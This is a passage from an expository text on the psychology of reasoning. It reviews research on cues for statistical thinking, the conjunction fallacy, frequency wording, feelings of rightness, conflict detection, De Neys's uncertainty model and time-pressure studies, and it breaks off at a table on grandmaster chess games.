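Someone who has often seen chance affect results in an activity may need no added cue. Nisbett and colleagues asked the participants in the David L. study about a football coach who finds that the most brilliant players at try-outs usually turn out only somewhat better than the rest. The statistical explanation is regression to the mean. An outstanding try-out usually reflects both skill and luck, and the luck is unlikely to last. If try-out and season scores have the same average and spread, and a correlation of .5, players who score 40 points above average at the try-out will average only 20 points above it during the season, even if none of them tries less hard.

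Participants chose among five explanations. One was statistical, and the others included jealous teammates and a coach too eager to find talent. A separate group read a version of the same story with a theatre director and brilliant auditions.

| Story | Experienced participants who chose the statistical explanation | Inexperienced participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 56% of 52 | 35% of 26 |
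| Acting | 59% of 17 | 29% of 62 |

Experience meant having played an organised team sport for the football story, and having had more than a bit part in a play for the acting story. The football result is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, but the acting result points the same way. Experience may have taught people how much performances vary, or athletes and actors may have heard the statistical explanation before. Nisbett and colleagues admit that their study cannot separate these two possibilities.

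The subject of a problem also makes a large difference to whether people think of a statistical rule. Nisbett and colleagues describe a study by Jepson, Krantz and Nisbett that compared problems about objectively measurable things, such as achievements and illness, with problems about subjective matters, such as personal preferences. In one objective problem, people judged whether baseball's World Series, which can last seven games, or football's single Super Bowl is the better way to find a champion. A typical statistical answer was that anyone can get lucky in one game. In a subjective problem, Henry must choose between two courses. Student evaluations favour course A, but he has attended one session of each and enjoyed course B more.

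On average, 41% of answers to the objective problems were statistical, compared with 12% for the subjective ones. (Fong and colleagues, summarising the same research, report slightly more than half and about a quarter.) The problems differed in structure as well as subject, so Fong and colleagues wrote matched sets in which each structure appeared with an obviously random event, an objective matter and a subjective one. In one of their experiments, the proportion of statistical answers was 91% for random events, 68% for objective matters and 56% for subjective ones. These figures are higher partly because three of the four groups had just received training, but objective problems still drew more statistical answers than subjective ones.

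Statistical answers may, however, suit subjective problems less well. Henry wants to know which course *he* will enjoy, and other students may have different tastes. Suppose his enjoyment of a single session typically differs by 2 points on a ten-point scale from his enjoyment of the whole course. The evaluations are then the better guide if his opinion of a course typically differs from the average student's by only 1 point, but his own visit is better if it differs by 3. The problem doesn't include this information, so the answer "He's got to choose for himself", which the researchers counted as nonstatistical, is not clearly a mistake.

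Nisbett and colleagues reply that statistical answers were fully appropriate to all the problems because each involved much uncertainty. They concede that they cannot prove this and that other people with statistical training might disagree. Their position is reasonable if it means only that Henry should consider how little one session tells him. It doesn't show that he should take course A, or that everyone who failed to mention sample size made an error.

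### Making the conjunction rule easier to see

The Linda problem avoids this difficulty because the conjunction rule holds whatever Linda is like. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to make the relation between the two statements more obvious. In one version, they added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the statement that Linda is a bank teller, so that it explicitly included feminist bank tellers. Even so, 57% of 75 untrained students rated the conjunction as more likely. In another version, students chose which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% of 60 chose the conjunction. Both figures are well below the 82% who made the error when rating the original statements.

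Besides clarifying the question, the "whether or not" wording may have made both the rule and the wrong answer more accessible. When separate groups rated the statements on a nine-point scale, the average likelihood was 3.3 for "bank teller" and 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", although the two describe the same possibilities. Just mentioning feminism made the statement sound more like Linda.

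Training helped when people judged only the two original statements, as in the short Linda problem. Among 64 social science graduate students who had all taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when rating these statements, less than half the rate among untrained undergraduates. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, but the accessibility account predicts such a gap if the graduate students knew the rule well and only needed to notice that it applied.

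Small changes had much larger effects in a problem about a health survey of men in British Columbia. Untrained students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot exceed the first. Tversky and Kahneman varied whether students also estimated how many men were over 55 before judging the combination, and whether they answered in percentages or in numbers out of 100 men. The table shows how many students gave the combination a higher estimate than heart attacks alone.

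| | No question about age alone | Age question first |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think both changes help people picture two groups of men and the overlap between them. Anyone who pictures this can see that the overlap is no larger than either group. Linda's occupation and her politics are properties of one person, which makes the same relation harder to see.

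A cue that brings one rule to mind may not bring another to mind. Since people often think statistically about sport and gambling, Tversky and Kahneman tested the conjunction rule in both. They asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it cannot be the better bet, but 65% of those playing for real money chose it. GRGRRR has a larger share of green, the more common colour, so it looks more typical of the die. The obvious role of chance did not make people notice that one event included the other.

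### The dispute over frequency wording

The large effect of asking for numbers of men became part of a wider dispute. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that apparently stable errors can vanish when researchers distinguish the probability of a single event from how often something happens. In a frequency version of the Linda problem, people estimate how many of 200 women who fit her description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) found that 82% to 88% of German-speaking students broke the conjunction rule with the usual probability wording. With the frequency wording, none of 20 broke it in one study and 3 of 23 did in another.

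Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute this difference to the meaning of the word "probability". In everyday language it can mean that something is plausible or makes a credible story. People also expect a speaker to tell them only what is relevant. The description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical, so they choose a meaning that makes the description useful. On this account, most people who rank the conjunction higher are sensibly answering a different question and have no error to correct.

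Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to explain "probability", as used in the Linda problem, to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, compared with 54 of the 55 explanations that 20 other students gave for "frequency". However, the students explained the word after giving their answers, so some may have chosen explanations that fitted those answers.

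Hertwig and Gigerenzer then tried to separate the effect of the word from the effect of picturing a group. When they described only Linda and didn't say how many women were like her, but still asked how many of these women were bank tellers, only 4 of 25 participants broke the rule. When they described 200 women, said that Linda had been picked from them at random, and asked for the *probability* that she was a bank teller, 16 of 24 did. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that the word matters more than the picture of a group. But the first version asks people to count women, while the second asks about one woman, so people may have to think about members of a group to answer the first, even without knowing the group's size.

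The errors in the health survey are also hard to explain by the meaning of "probability", since the question never used the word. It asked what percentage of the men surveyed fitted a description, and 65% of students still made the error. Part of the advantage of frequency wording also comes from the form of the answer. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that people break the rule about 30 percentage points less often when they give estimates than when they rank statements, and most comparisons had paired frequencies with estimates and probabilities with rankings. Ambiguity in the word "probability" probably explains some of the errors about Linda, but not all.

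*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes a disagreement that Hertwig and Kahneman tested together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people mostly obeyed the conjunction rule when they estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". But when separate groups each estimated one of the numbers, the average was higher for the second. Hertwig objected that "and" can join two groups into a larger one, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", in which case the second number should be higher.

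The three researchers therefore used frequency wording throughout but varied the phrase that joined the two categories. Each participant was given only one of the groups being compared and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to it. In the first experiment, everyone also estimated how many were high school teachers. In the second, participants estimated only the target category, and in the third, they ranked the target category and five others before estimating each one. The table gives the average estimates.

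| Category | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Both, joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Frequency wording alone did not remove the effect. When the categories appeared alongside others, people gave higher estimates for "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" than for "bank tellers", although the longer phrase is hard to read as combining two groups into a larger one. The effect disappeared for this phrase and for the "who are" wording when people judged the category on its own, which surprised Kahneman. He suggested that people read a single item more carefully and so notice that the phrase narrows the group, whereas other categories encourage them to compare how well each fits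 Linda.

Hertwig pointed out that between the second and third experiments the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for the "and are" phrase hardly changed. The other categories may therefore have made bank tellers seem rarer without making feminist bank tellers seem more common. The two experiments also had different instructions and drew students from different universities, so the categories alone may not explain the change. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman agreed that the experiments had revealed conditions in which people stop relying on resemblance.

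### Judging options separately or side by side

Frequency wording thus works best when the same person judges both categories. Comparison has a similar effect on everyday purchases. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked people to value one or both of two dinnerware sets. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and some broken ones, for a total of 40 according to the reference entry *Less is better effect*. The larger set is worth at least as much, since a buyer can throw the broken pieces away. Yet people who saw only the smaller set valued it more highly than people who saw only the larger set valued theirs. People who saw both valued the larger set more.

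Hsee found the same reversal with ice cream. One seller puts 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looks underfilled, and another puts 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflows. The table shows how much 69 students were willing to pay on average.

| | 8 ounces, underfilled cup | 7 ounces, overfilled cup |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one serving | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Students who saw both | $1.85 | $1.56 |

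Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see whether a cup is full or a set has broken pieces. When the two servings are side by side, people can compare them directly, and the extra ounce becomes obvious.

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their replication of Hsee's work as mostly successful. A conference summary from the psychological society SIPS, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports results from 403 participants. When people saw only one option, the preference for less appeared in all three repeated experiments. For the ice cream, the effect was 0.32 standard deviations, down from 0.74 in the original. Support was weaker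 for the reversal when people saw both options, even though that result seems more obvious.

Showing one person both options is a cue because the relevant rules concern the *relation* between two judgments. Under the conjunction rule, feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers among women like Linda, whatever the number of tellers. A person who gives only one estimate has nothing to check it against. Someone who sees two dinnerware sets with the same 24 pieces can easily see what the larger set adds. Seeing both options also gives the person a clue about what the researcher chose to vary.

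This helps explain a result in the David L. study. Students who read about only one kind of visit trusted the randomly chosen visits less. When people in two follow-up studies compared the two kinds directly, more of them judged the random selection to be the better evidence, recognising an advantage that the first groups had missed.

Comparing options does not always bring the right rule to mind. In the original Linda problem, people saw both statements and most still ranked the conjunction as more likely. A difference between separate groups also does not always show that anyone has made an error. Hertwig warns that such comparisons can lead to absurd conclusions, and cites a paper by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum on how to show in this way that 9 is greater than 221. People who see only 9 may compare it with other small numbers, and those who see only 221 with much larger ones. Similarly,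 a student who would pay $2.26 for an overflowing cup has not broken any rule. The contradiction appears only when the researcher compares that price with what somebody else would pay for a larger serving.

### Roles and earlier problems

Cues can also come from outside the problem. In Kahneman's example from perception, people who see a large green letter and a small blue one think of green first, but an instruction to look for the smaller letter makes its features more accessible. An instruction about how to approach a problem could direct attention in a similar way. Zukier and Pepitone reported in 1984 that people gave more weight to base rates when told to think like statisticians. This instruction does not supply a base rate or a formula, so it can help only people who already have some idea of what a statistician would consider. Some participants may also have used the base rates because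 they guessed that the researchers wanted them to.

Solving an earlier problem can also bring a rule to mind. Hoover and Healy reported in 2017 that people were more likely to solve the bat-and-ball problem if they had first solved an equation with the same structure. The words "a bat and a ball" do not make most students think of algebra, but after solving the equation, they may recognise that the ball's price appears twice, once by itself and once as part of the bat's price.

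It is less clear that the equation makes a general rule more accessible, because some people may only repeat the steps they have just carried out, without seeing why they apply. A problem with a different structure would help to test this, because copying the steps would give a wrong answer. The equation also gives people much more help than the name of a rule would. When Fong and colleagues told participants only that the law of large numbers might be useful, the participants' answers did not improve.

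## How people come to doubt a first answer

Wording that hints at a rule can help people who would otherwise overlook it, but many problems contain no hint. If the first answer feels right and nobody says it is wrong, something in the person's own thinking has to start the deliberation. Psychologists have looked for this trigger in how easily the first answer came to mind and in whether it conflicts with another possible answer.

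### The feeling of rightness

According to Ackerman and Thompson (2017), an intuitive process produces a first answer along with a feeling of rightness, which is the person's confidence in that answer. They distinguish this feeling from final confidence, the person's estimate of how likely their final answer is to be correct. Only the feeling of rightness comes early enough to affect whether the person thinks further.

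In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) tested this idea with the two-response procedure. Participants also rated how right their first answer felt. The researchers recorded how long each person spent on the second answer, called rethinking time, and whether they changed their first answer. When a first answer felt more right, people spent less time rethinking it and changed it less often.

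Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, report that this pattern has appeared with base-rate problems, syllogisms and Wason's four-card problem. They also note that confidence and accuracy correlate only weakly in many reasoning tasks, so people can feel confident in a wrong answer.

Much of the feeling that an answer is right seems to come from fluency, the ease with which the answer comes to mind. In the 2011 experiment with base-rate problems, first answers that were faster than a person's median felt more right than slower ones. People gave slower first answers to conflict problems than to no-conflict problems, rated those answers lower, spent longer rethinking them and changed them more often. In a later experiment on the four-card problem, 104 people judged one card at a time. They were quick to choose cards named in the rule, felt surer of those choices and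 reconsidered them less, although matching a card to the words of the rule is not a logical reason to turn it over.

A fast answer might feel right because it came to mind quickly or because the person entered it quickly. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, varied how long it took people to enter an answer after thinking of it. In two experiments, they found no evidence that this affected either the feeling of rightness or later reflection, which suggests that both depend on how quickly the answer comes to mind.

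### Does the feeling itself cause rethinking?

*Rethinking fast and slow* treats the link between low ratings and long rethinking as evidence that such feelings help determine how much people deliberate. But a difficult problem could cause both the low rating and the long rethinking, without either affecting the other. Wang and Thompson therefore tried to change the feeling without changing how fluently the answer came to mind.

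In their first experiment, 64 students judged whether the conclusions of 32 syllogisms followed from the premises. After each answer, the students said whether their chance of getting the problem right on another try was higher or lower than a randomly chosen percentage that was low (10% or 20%) or high (80% or 90%). They then rated from 0 to 100 how right their answer felt, and said whether they wanted to try the problem again to improve their score.

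The syllogisms also differed in difficulty. A person can check an easy one by imagining a single arrangement of the people it describes. For example, if all of the dentists are painters and all of the painters are bicyclists, then some bicyclists are dentists. Harder ones require imagining at least two arrangements. If none of the dentists are painters and all of the painters are bicyclists, then some bicyclists are not dentists, whether or not any dentists are bicyclists.

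Students took an average of 14.5 seconds to read and answer each of the easier syllogisms and 16.7 seconds for each of the harder ones. Their answers to the easier ones felt more right (84.9 against 80.5), and they wanted to retry fewer of them (18% against 23%). Seeing a high random percentage raised the average rating from 81.6 to 83.8 but had no detectable effect on which problems students wanted to retry. A second experiment with another 64 students gave similar results.

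Wang and Thompson suggest that the percentages changed how people rated their experience but not the experience itself, and that fluency drives the wish to reconsider. The percentages may also have affected that wish too little to detect. They moved the ratings by 2.2 points, half as much as difficulty did, and a proportional change in the wish to reconsider would have been only about 2.5 percentage points. The students also never had to solve a problem again, and 14 seconds, even including reading time, is long for an intuitive answer. The experiments give good evidence that people are more willing to reconsider answers that come slowly, but they leave open whether the feeling of rightness has any separate effect.

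### Signs of doubt in wrong answers

Besides slow, halting answers, another possible source of doubt is conflict detection, which often shows only as lower confidence or a slower response. Researchers look for it in people who give the tempting answer. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* explains that if these people never consider the rule, they should respond the same way to a conflict problem and to a no-conflict version of it.

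One problem describes Paul, who is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and invests a lot of time in his career. He is one of 1,000 people in a study, 995 of them nurses and 5 doctors. Most people say he is a doctor. In the no-conflict version, 995 are doctors and 5 are nurses. Even people who answer "doctor" both times tend to take longer when most of the group are nurses.

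People who answer conflict problems incorrectly also tend to be less confident in their answers. In the base-rate experiment in *Biased but in Doubt*, students solved 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the no-conflict problems correctly, and their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflict problems. The correct answers are unlikely to explain this whole difference. If students had been less confident only in the fifth of their answers that were correct, their confidence in those answers would have had to fall by about 50% to lower the average by 10%.

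Brain imaging evidence also fits the idea that people can detect a conflict without overriding their first answer. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) describes a 2008 study in which the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting conflict, was more active during conflict problems whichever answer people gave. The right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with holding back responses, was more active only when people chose the base-rate answer. However, activity in a brain region is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking.

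Base-rate problems state the relevant numbers, which may make a conflict easy to notice. The bat-and-ball problem is a harder test because the correct answer, 5 cents, doesn't appear in it. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) reports a study in which 248 students solved a standard problem of this type and a control version. In the control, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so subtracting one number from the other gives the right price for the banana, 90 cents. Students who gave the tempting wrong answer to the standard problem were less confident in it than in their answer to the control.

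### Does substitution go unnoticed?

De Neys and colleagues conclude that people who answer 10 cents have some sense that something is wrong, and so are not "happy fools." This challenges the usual account of attribute substitution, which holds that people don't notice the substitution. It also goes against the default-interventionist view, which implies, as Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) point out, that people who rely on intuition alone will not detect the conflict.

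However, a person can doubt an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Someone who feels slightly unsure about the answer "10 cents" may still believe they answered the question as written, in which the bat costs $1 *more than* the ball. The results are evidence against the claim that substitution leaves people completely confident, but not against the claim that they don't realise they have answered a different question. To test the second claim, researchers would have to ask people what they thought the question was.

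People can also be less sure of a tempting answer than of the answer to an easy problem, yet still be much surer than they should be. A student who is 95% sure of the banana's price and 80% sure of the ball's has some doubt, but little reason to do the sum again. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* treats people who give the tempting answers as overconfident and attributes their overconfidence to the answers themselves.

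### A monitor that must already know the answer

If people can sense that an intuitive answer conflicts with a rule, a theory has to explain how they do so before deliberating. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the older theories cannot explain this. They usually hold that System 2 monitors System 1's answers and steps in when they conflict with its own. But if only deliberation can produce the answer of 5 cents, a person must already have deliberated to notice that 10 cents conflicts with it, so noticing the conflict cannot be what starts the deliberation.

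De Neys finds the same difficulty in several attempts to repair the theory. One proposal is that System 2 always runs a light check and uses its full effort only when the check finds a problem. If the light check can work out the rule's answer, that answer doesn't require much effort, and if it can't, there is nothing to compare the first answer with. Adding a third system to compare the other two doesn't help, because it can't compare them until System 2 has produced an answer.

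Other theorists, including Sloman, avoid the problem by proposing that both kinds of process start together. De Neys objects that this would waste effort on the many problems that intuition gets right. Fast thinking would also lose its advantage, because people would have to wait for the slow answer to find out whether it agreed with the fast one. A theorist could instead claim that people never begin to deliberate on their own once they have an intuitive answer. De Neys accepts that this view is consistent, but it cannot explain why some people correct themselves without prompting.

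The argument is most convincing when noticing an error means comparing it with the right answer. People can also find an error by checking their answer. Adding up the two prices, for example, shows that 10 cents is wrong but not what the right answer is. But adding them already takes some deliberation, so a theory still has to explain what prompts people to check.

### Competing intuitions and a threshold

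De Neys proposes that both answers can come to mind intuitively, because he thinks no answer belongs only to fast or only to slow thinking. He illustrates this with two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. Anyone who learned fractions at school may also quickly sense that one in ten is better.

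In the model, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on how well practice has tied the answer to features of the problem. Uncertainty, *U*, depends on the difference between the two strengths:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The closer the two strengths are, the greater the uncertainty, *U*. Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls back below it. Calculating *U* takes no effort and doesn't require knowing which answer is right, so the model avoids the problem of the monitor.

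Suppose the threshold for deliberation is .70. One person's intuition favours the large tray with a strength of .90 and the small tray with a strength of .30. Uncertainty is 1 − (.90 − .30) = .40, which is below the threshold, so this person chooses the large tray without deliberating. Without the competing intuition, uncertainty would have been only 1 − .90 = .10. The model can therefore explain why people who give a wrong answer are less confident than they are on a control problem but still don't deliberate.

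For a second person, the strengths are .80 for the large tray and .60 for the small tray, so uncertainty is .80 and deliberation begins. If comparing the percentages gradually reduces the strength of the large tray to .20, uncertainty first rises to 1, when both strengths are .60, and then falls to .60 as the difference grows to .40. Deliberation stops, and the person chooses the small tray.

Deliberation stops when uncertainty is low enough, even if the answer is wrong, so the second person could also stop by finding a reason to prefer the large tray. Raising the strength of that preference from .80 to .95 would reduce uncertainty to .65, and the person would then choose wrongly after deliberating. With these numbers, deliberation stops if the gap in favour of the large tray grows by a little over .10, whereas reversing the preference takes a shift of more than .50.

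The formula also covers problems that bring only one answer to mind, or none. A single intuition with a strength of .80 gives an uncertainty of .20, and having no intuition gives an uncertainty of 1, so the person has to deliberate. A weakness is that two very faint intuitions of equal strength produce as much uncertainty as two very strong ones. De Neys suggests multiplying the formula by both strengths:

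U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

Two intuitions of strength .10 then give an uncertainty of .01, and two of strength .90 give .81. But if either strength is zero, *U* is also zero, so a person with no idea of the answer would never start to deliberate. De Neys offers both formulas as possibilities for others to test, and nobody can yet measure the strengths independently of people's behavior.

He also admits that the stopping condition is incomplete, because some conflicts never resolve and people cannot deliberate forever. He suggests that people may lose interest over time or turn to something more rewarding, but he has not built this into the model.

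Researchers also disagree about what uncertainty feels like. De Neys assumes people are conscious of their uncertainty, even if they cannot explain it, but sees no need to treat it as an emotion. In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos give emotion a role in triggering deliberation.

### Does the model explain too few switches?

Kołeczek and Sekerdej (2023), in *Switching between system 1 and system 2*, object that the model explains a switch to deliberation only when people have competing intuitions or none. In the bat-and-ball problem, intuition can do the easy subtraction that gives 10 cents but probably not the algebra that gives 5. Someone who has seen the puzzle before may remember the answer, but remembering it doesn't help if the prices are different. The model therefore doesn't explain why a person with one strong, wrong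 intuition would doubt it.

They add that deliberation can start for reasons unrelated to a second answer, such as an instruction to think carefully or text that is hard to read. They also doubt that competing answers always have the predicted effect. Many experiments print both options on the page, which should bring both to mind, yet this doesn't make people more reflective. People like Gould also still feel the pull of the wrong answer after working out the right one, although under the model deliberation should have weakened that pull.

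Kołeczek and Sekerdej propose two changes to the model. First, the competing intuition could be just a suspicion that the first answer is wrong, or that the problem needs algebra. People can learn to be suspicious of riddles without being able to solve them quickly. Second, disfluency, a sense that thinking isn't going smoothly, could also start deliberation.

De Neys replies that he set out to explain how people start deliberating without outside help. He agrees that a fuller model should include instructions and other external triggers, which might lower the threshold or change the strength of an intuition. He also says the model explains how a switch can succeed, and he doesn't claim that it always does. If the rule's answer comes to mind only weakly, people will stay with the tempting one.

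He is less willing to accept disfluency as an explanation. If people find conflict problems less fluent, he argues, a theory has to explain why, and the likely reason is that a second answer is competing with the first. That demand is fair when the two versions of a problem are equally easy to read. But a person can also stumble over the words "$1 more than the ball" without having another answer in mind, and that may be enough to make them reconsider.

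The reply does not settle the bat-and-ball example. De Neys concedes that in unfamiliar areas, where people have had no chance to practise a rule until it becomes automatic, only deliberation can produce the rule's answer. By his own argument, people in those areas have no reliable internal signal that they need to deliberate. The suggestion that people can simply suspect an answer supplies a signal, and it fits the formula if the second intuition is "not 10 cents" instead of "5 cents". But it does not explain where the suspicion comes from.

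### Differences between people

Average confidence can fall even if only some people detect the conflict. An average drop of 10 points could mean that each person is 10 points less sure, or that one in five is 50 points less sure and the rest notice nothing. Pennycook and colleagues conclude from four experiments with base-rate problems that detection sometimes fails. In their model, a problem first brings one or more intuitive answers to mind, and the person may then detect a conflict between them. The person deliberates only after detecting a conflict, and may then either support the first answer or override it. Two people who both call Paul a doctor may therefore have gone wrong at different points, one by missing the conflict and the other by noticing it and explaining it away.

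People may also differ in how much doubt they need before they reconsider. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics* treats a person's confidence and their threshold for acting on it as separate influences, alongside cognitive ability. In De Neys's terms, an uncertainty of .60 would start deliberation in someone with a threshold of .50 but not one of .70. De Neys suggests that people who enjoy thinking or are more open to changing their minds may have lower thresholds.

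His formula also helps explain Burič's finding that people who had learned the rules better were not consistently better at detecting conflicts. Suppose the tempting answer has a strength of .80. Uncertainty rises from .20 to 1 as the strength of the rule's answer grows from 0 to .80, then falls to .80 as that strength grows to 1. Learning a rule should therefore increase doubt at first and later reduce it, so a simple correlation between learning and doubt might be weak even if the model is right.

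### Do the test items create the doubt?

Detection studies compare two versions of a problem that should differ only in whether they contain a conflict, but such pairs are hard to write. The control in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* leaves out the phrase "more than", which also makes it easier to understand. Students may have been less sure of the standard problem because its wording was more complicated. In base-rate problems the wording is nearly identical, but the no-conflict version gives people two reasons for the same answer. A difference in confidence may therefore come from unusual confidence when the numbers and the description agree, rather than particular doubt when they disagree.

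Problems with no tempting answer can help separate these possibilities. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* compares the standard puzzles with similarly structured problems that bring no answer immediately to mind. If tempting answers make people overconfident, then confidence should predict correctness better on the problems without them.

Another objection is that people may respond to a superficial feature that happens to accompany the correct answer. In a commentary on De Neys's article, Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek give the example of information repeated in an argument's premises. If valid arguments repeat information more often than invalid ones, people could seem sensitive to logic when they are only noticing the repetition. Similarly, the number 995 is striking enough to make someone hesitate over Paul even if they have never thought about base rates.

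De Neys thinks it unlikely that people would have picked up such accidental signals in so many different kinds of task. He expects that practice with a rule leaves people with at least a rough intuitive version of it, but accepts that only further experiments can settle this. He also cites studies by Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016) and by Mata, Ferreira, Voss and Kollei (2017) that did not find the usual signs of detection.

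Which explanation is right matters for the accessibility account. A person who hesitates because a number looks odd has a reason to think again but may not have the relevant rule in mind when doing so.

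## Time pressure, mental load and requests to think harder

Researchers can change how much people deliberate without telling them anything about the relevant rule. A deadline or a memory task makes deliberation harder, while a request to wait, reflect or explain an answer encourages it. If accuracy on conflict problems falls under a deadline or memory task, some correct answers must depend on deliberation. A rise in accuracy when people are asked to think harder means that they had been stopping too soon.

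### Checking, recalling and carrying out

As with a cue or a warning, final accuracy alone does not show which step a deadline disrupted. Someone given ten seconds for the bat-and-ball problem may not have time to check their answer by adding the two prices. They may have time to see that 10 cents is wrong but not to think of using an equation, or they may set up the equation but fail to solve it.

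Requests to think harder are mainly meant to make people check their answers, and they don't include reminders of base rates or the conjunction rule. More time may also help people recall a rule or finish a calculation. A memory task should interfere most with rules that take several steps, because people need working memory to keep track of the steps while resisting the tempting answer.

Neutral problems have no tempting wrong answer, so they can help researchers distinguish doubting a first answer from recalling the rule or doing the calculation. If a deadline lowers accuracy on neutral problems as much as on conflict problems, it is probably disrupting recall or calculation.

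### Deadlines and memory tasks

The more benefit people see in something, the less risk they tend to see in it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that both judgments come from a general feeling about the thing. In their first experiment, they put people under time pressure to limit analytic thought, and this inverse relationship became stronger. In a second, they gave people information designed to make something, such as nuclear power, seem more or less attractive overall. Judgments of both its risks and its benefits changed accordingly.

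These results fit attribute substitution, in which people answer "How do I feel about it?" instead of two harder questions about risk and benefit. They don't show that hurried people made more mistakes, because there is no rule for how closely risk and benefit should be related. The relationship could also be stronger under time pressure because hurried people worked out one rating and reversed it to get the other, without relying on a feeling.

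Syllogisms give a clearer test because they have correct answers. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since cats also need water and aren't flowers. Belief bias is accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, or rejecting a valid one because its conclusion is not. Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that people who had to judge syllogisms within 10 seconds showed substantially more belief bias and gave substantially fewer logically correct answers than people without a time limit.

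De Neys found a similar effect in 2006 by having people judge syllogisms while remembering a pattern of dots. The memory task lowered accuracy when belief and logic led to different answers, but not when they led to the same one. People with more working memory did better on problems where the two conflicted, but the memory task harmed their performance about as much as everyone else's.

General distraction is an unlikely explanation for that pattern, because it should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of problem. But the pattern doesn't show which step the memory task disrupted. People can get the no-conflict problems right from belief alone, without recalling or applying any logic, so the memory task could have interfered with checking, with recalling the logic or with applying it.

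### When a deadline changes nothing

A deadline has to leave people enough time to read the problem, so that they don't guess without knowing the question, but not so much that it doesn't restrict them. Bago and De Neys therefore based their limit on how long people took to read a problem and click at random. Evans and Curtis-Holmes allowed 10 seconds. Wang and Thompson's students took about 15 seconds to read and answer an easy syllogism, so the 10-second limit probably forced many people to hurry, though it left some time for reasoning.

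Guessing can hide how much a deadline lowers accuracy. Suppose people with unlimited time solve 40% of a set of two-option conflict problems, and hurrying lowers this to 35% among those who finish reading. If a fifth of people don't finish and guess, overall accuracy will be 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%, a fall of 2 percentage points instead of 5. No-conflict problems can reveal the guessing. If people normally solve 95% of them, the same amount of guessing would reduce this to 86%.

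Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, point out that shorter presentation times did not increase belief bias in a 2009 study by Evans, Handley and Bacon. Such a result may mean that the correct answers came quickly and without deliberation. It may also mean that the time limit was too generous, that people without a limit weren't deliberating either, or that nobody knew the rule that time pressure was meant to keep them from using.

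To interpret a null result, researchers need evidence that the deadline shortened thinking time and that people with more time used it to reach better answers. A memory task raises the same difficulty, because people can protect their reasoning by neglecting what they were supposed to remember.

### Chess players short of time

Practice might remove the need for deliberation. Kahneman cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced people who work under pressure, such as fire captains, rarely choose between options because usually only one comes to mind. If expertise consists mainly of recognising familiar situations, time pressure should do little harm to experts' judgments.

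Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, tested this prediction with chess tournament records. They compared games by 20 grandmasters who met in both standard and blitz tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999. Standard games allowed about 3 minutes per move, and blitz games about 7.5 seconds. They analyzed 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents.

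A chess program compared every scored move with the best one it could find and measured the difference in pawns. Vidulich and Tsang counted any move worse than the program's choice as a blunder, however small the difference.

| | Standard games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
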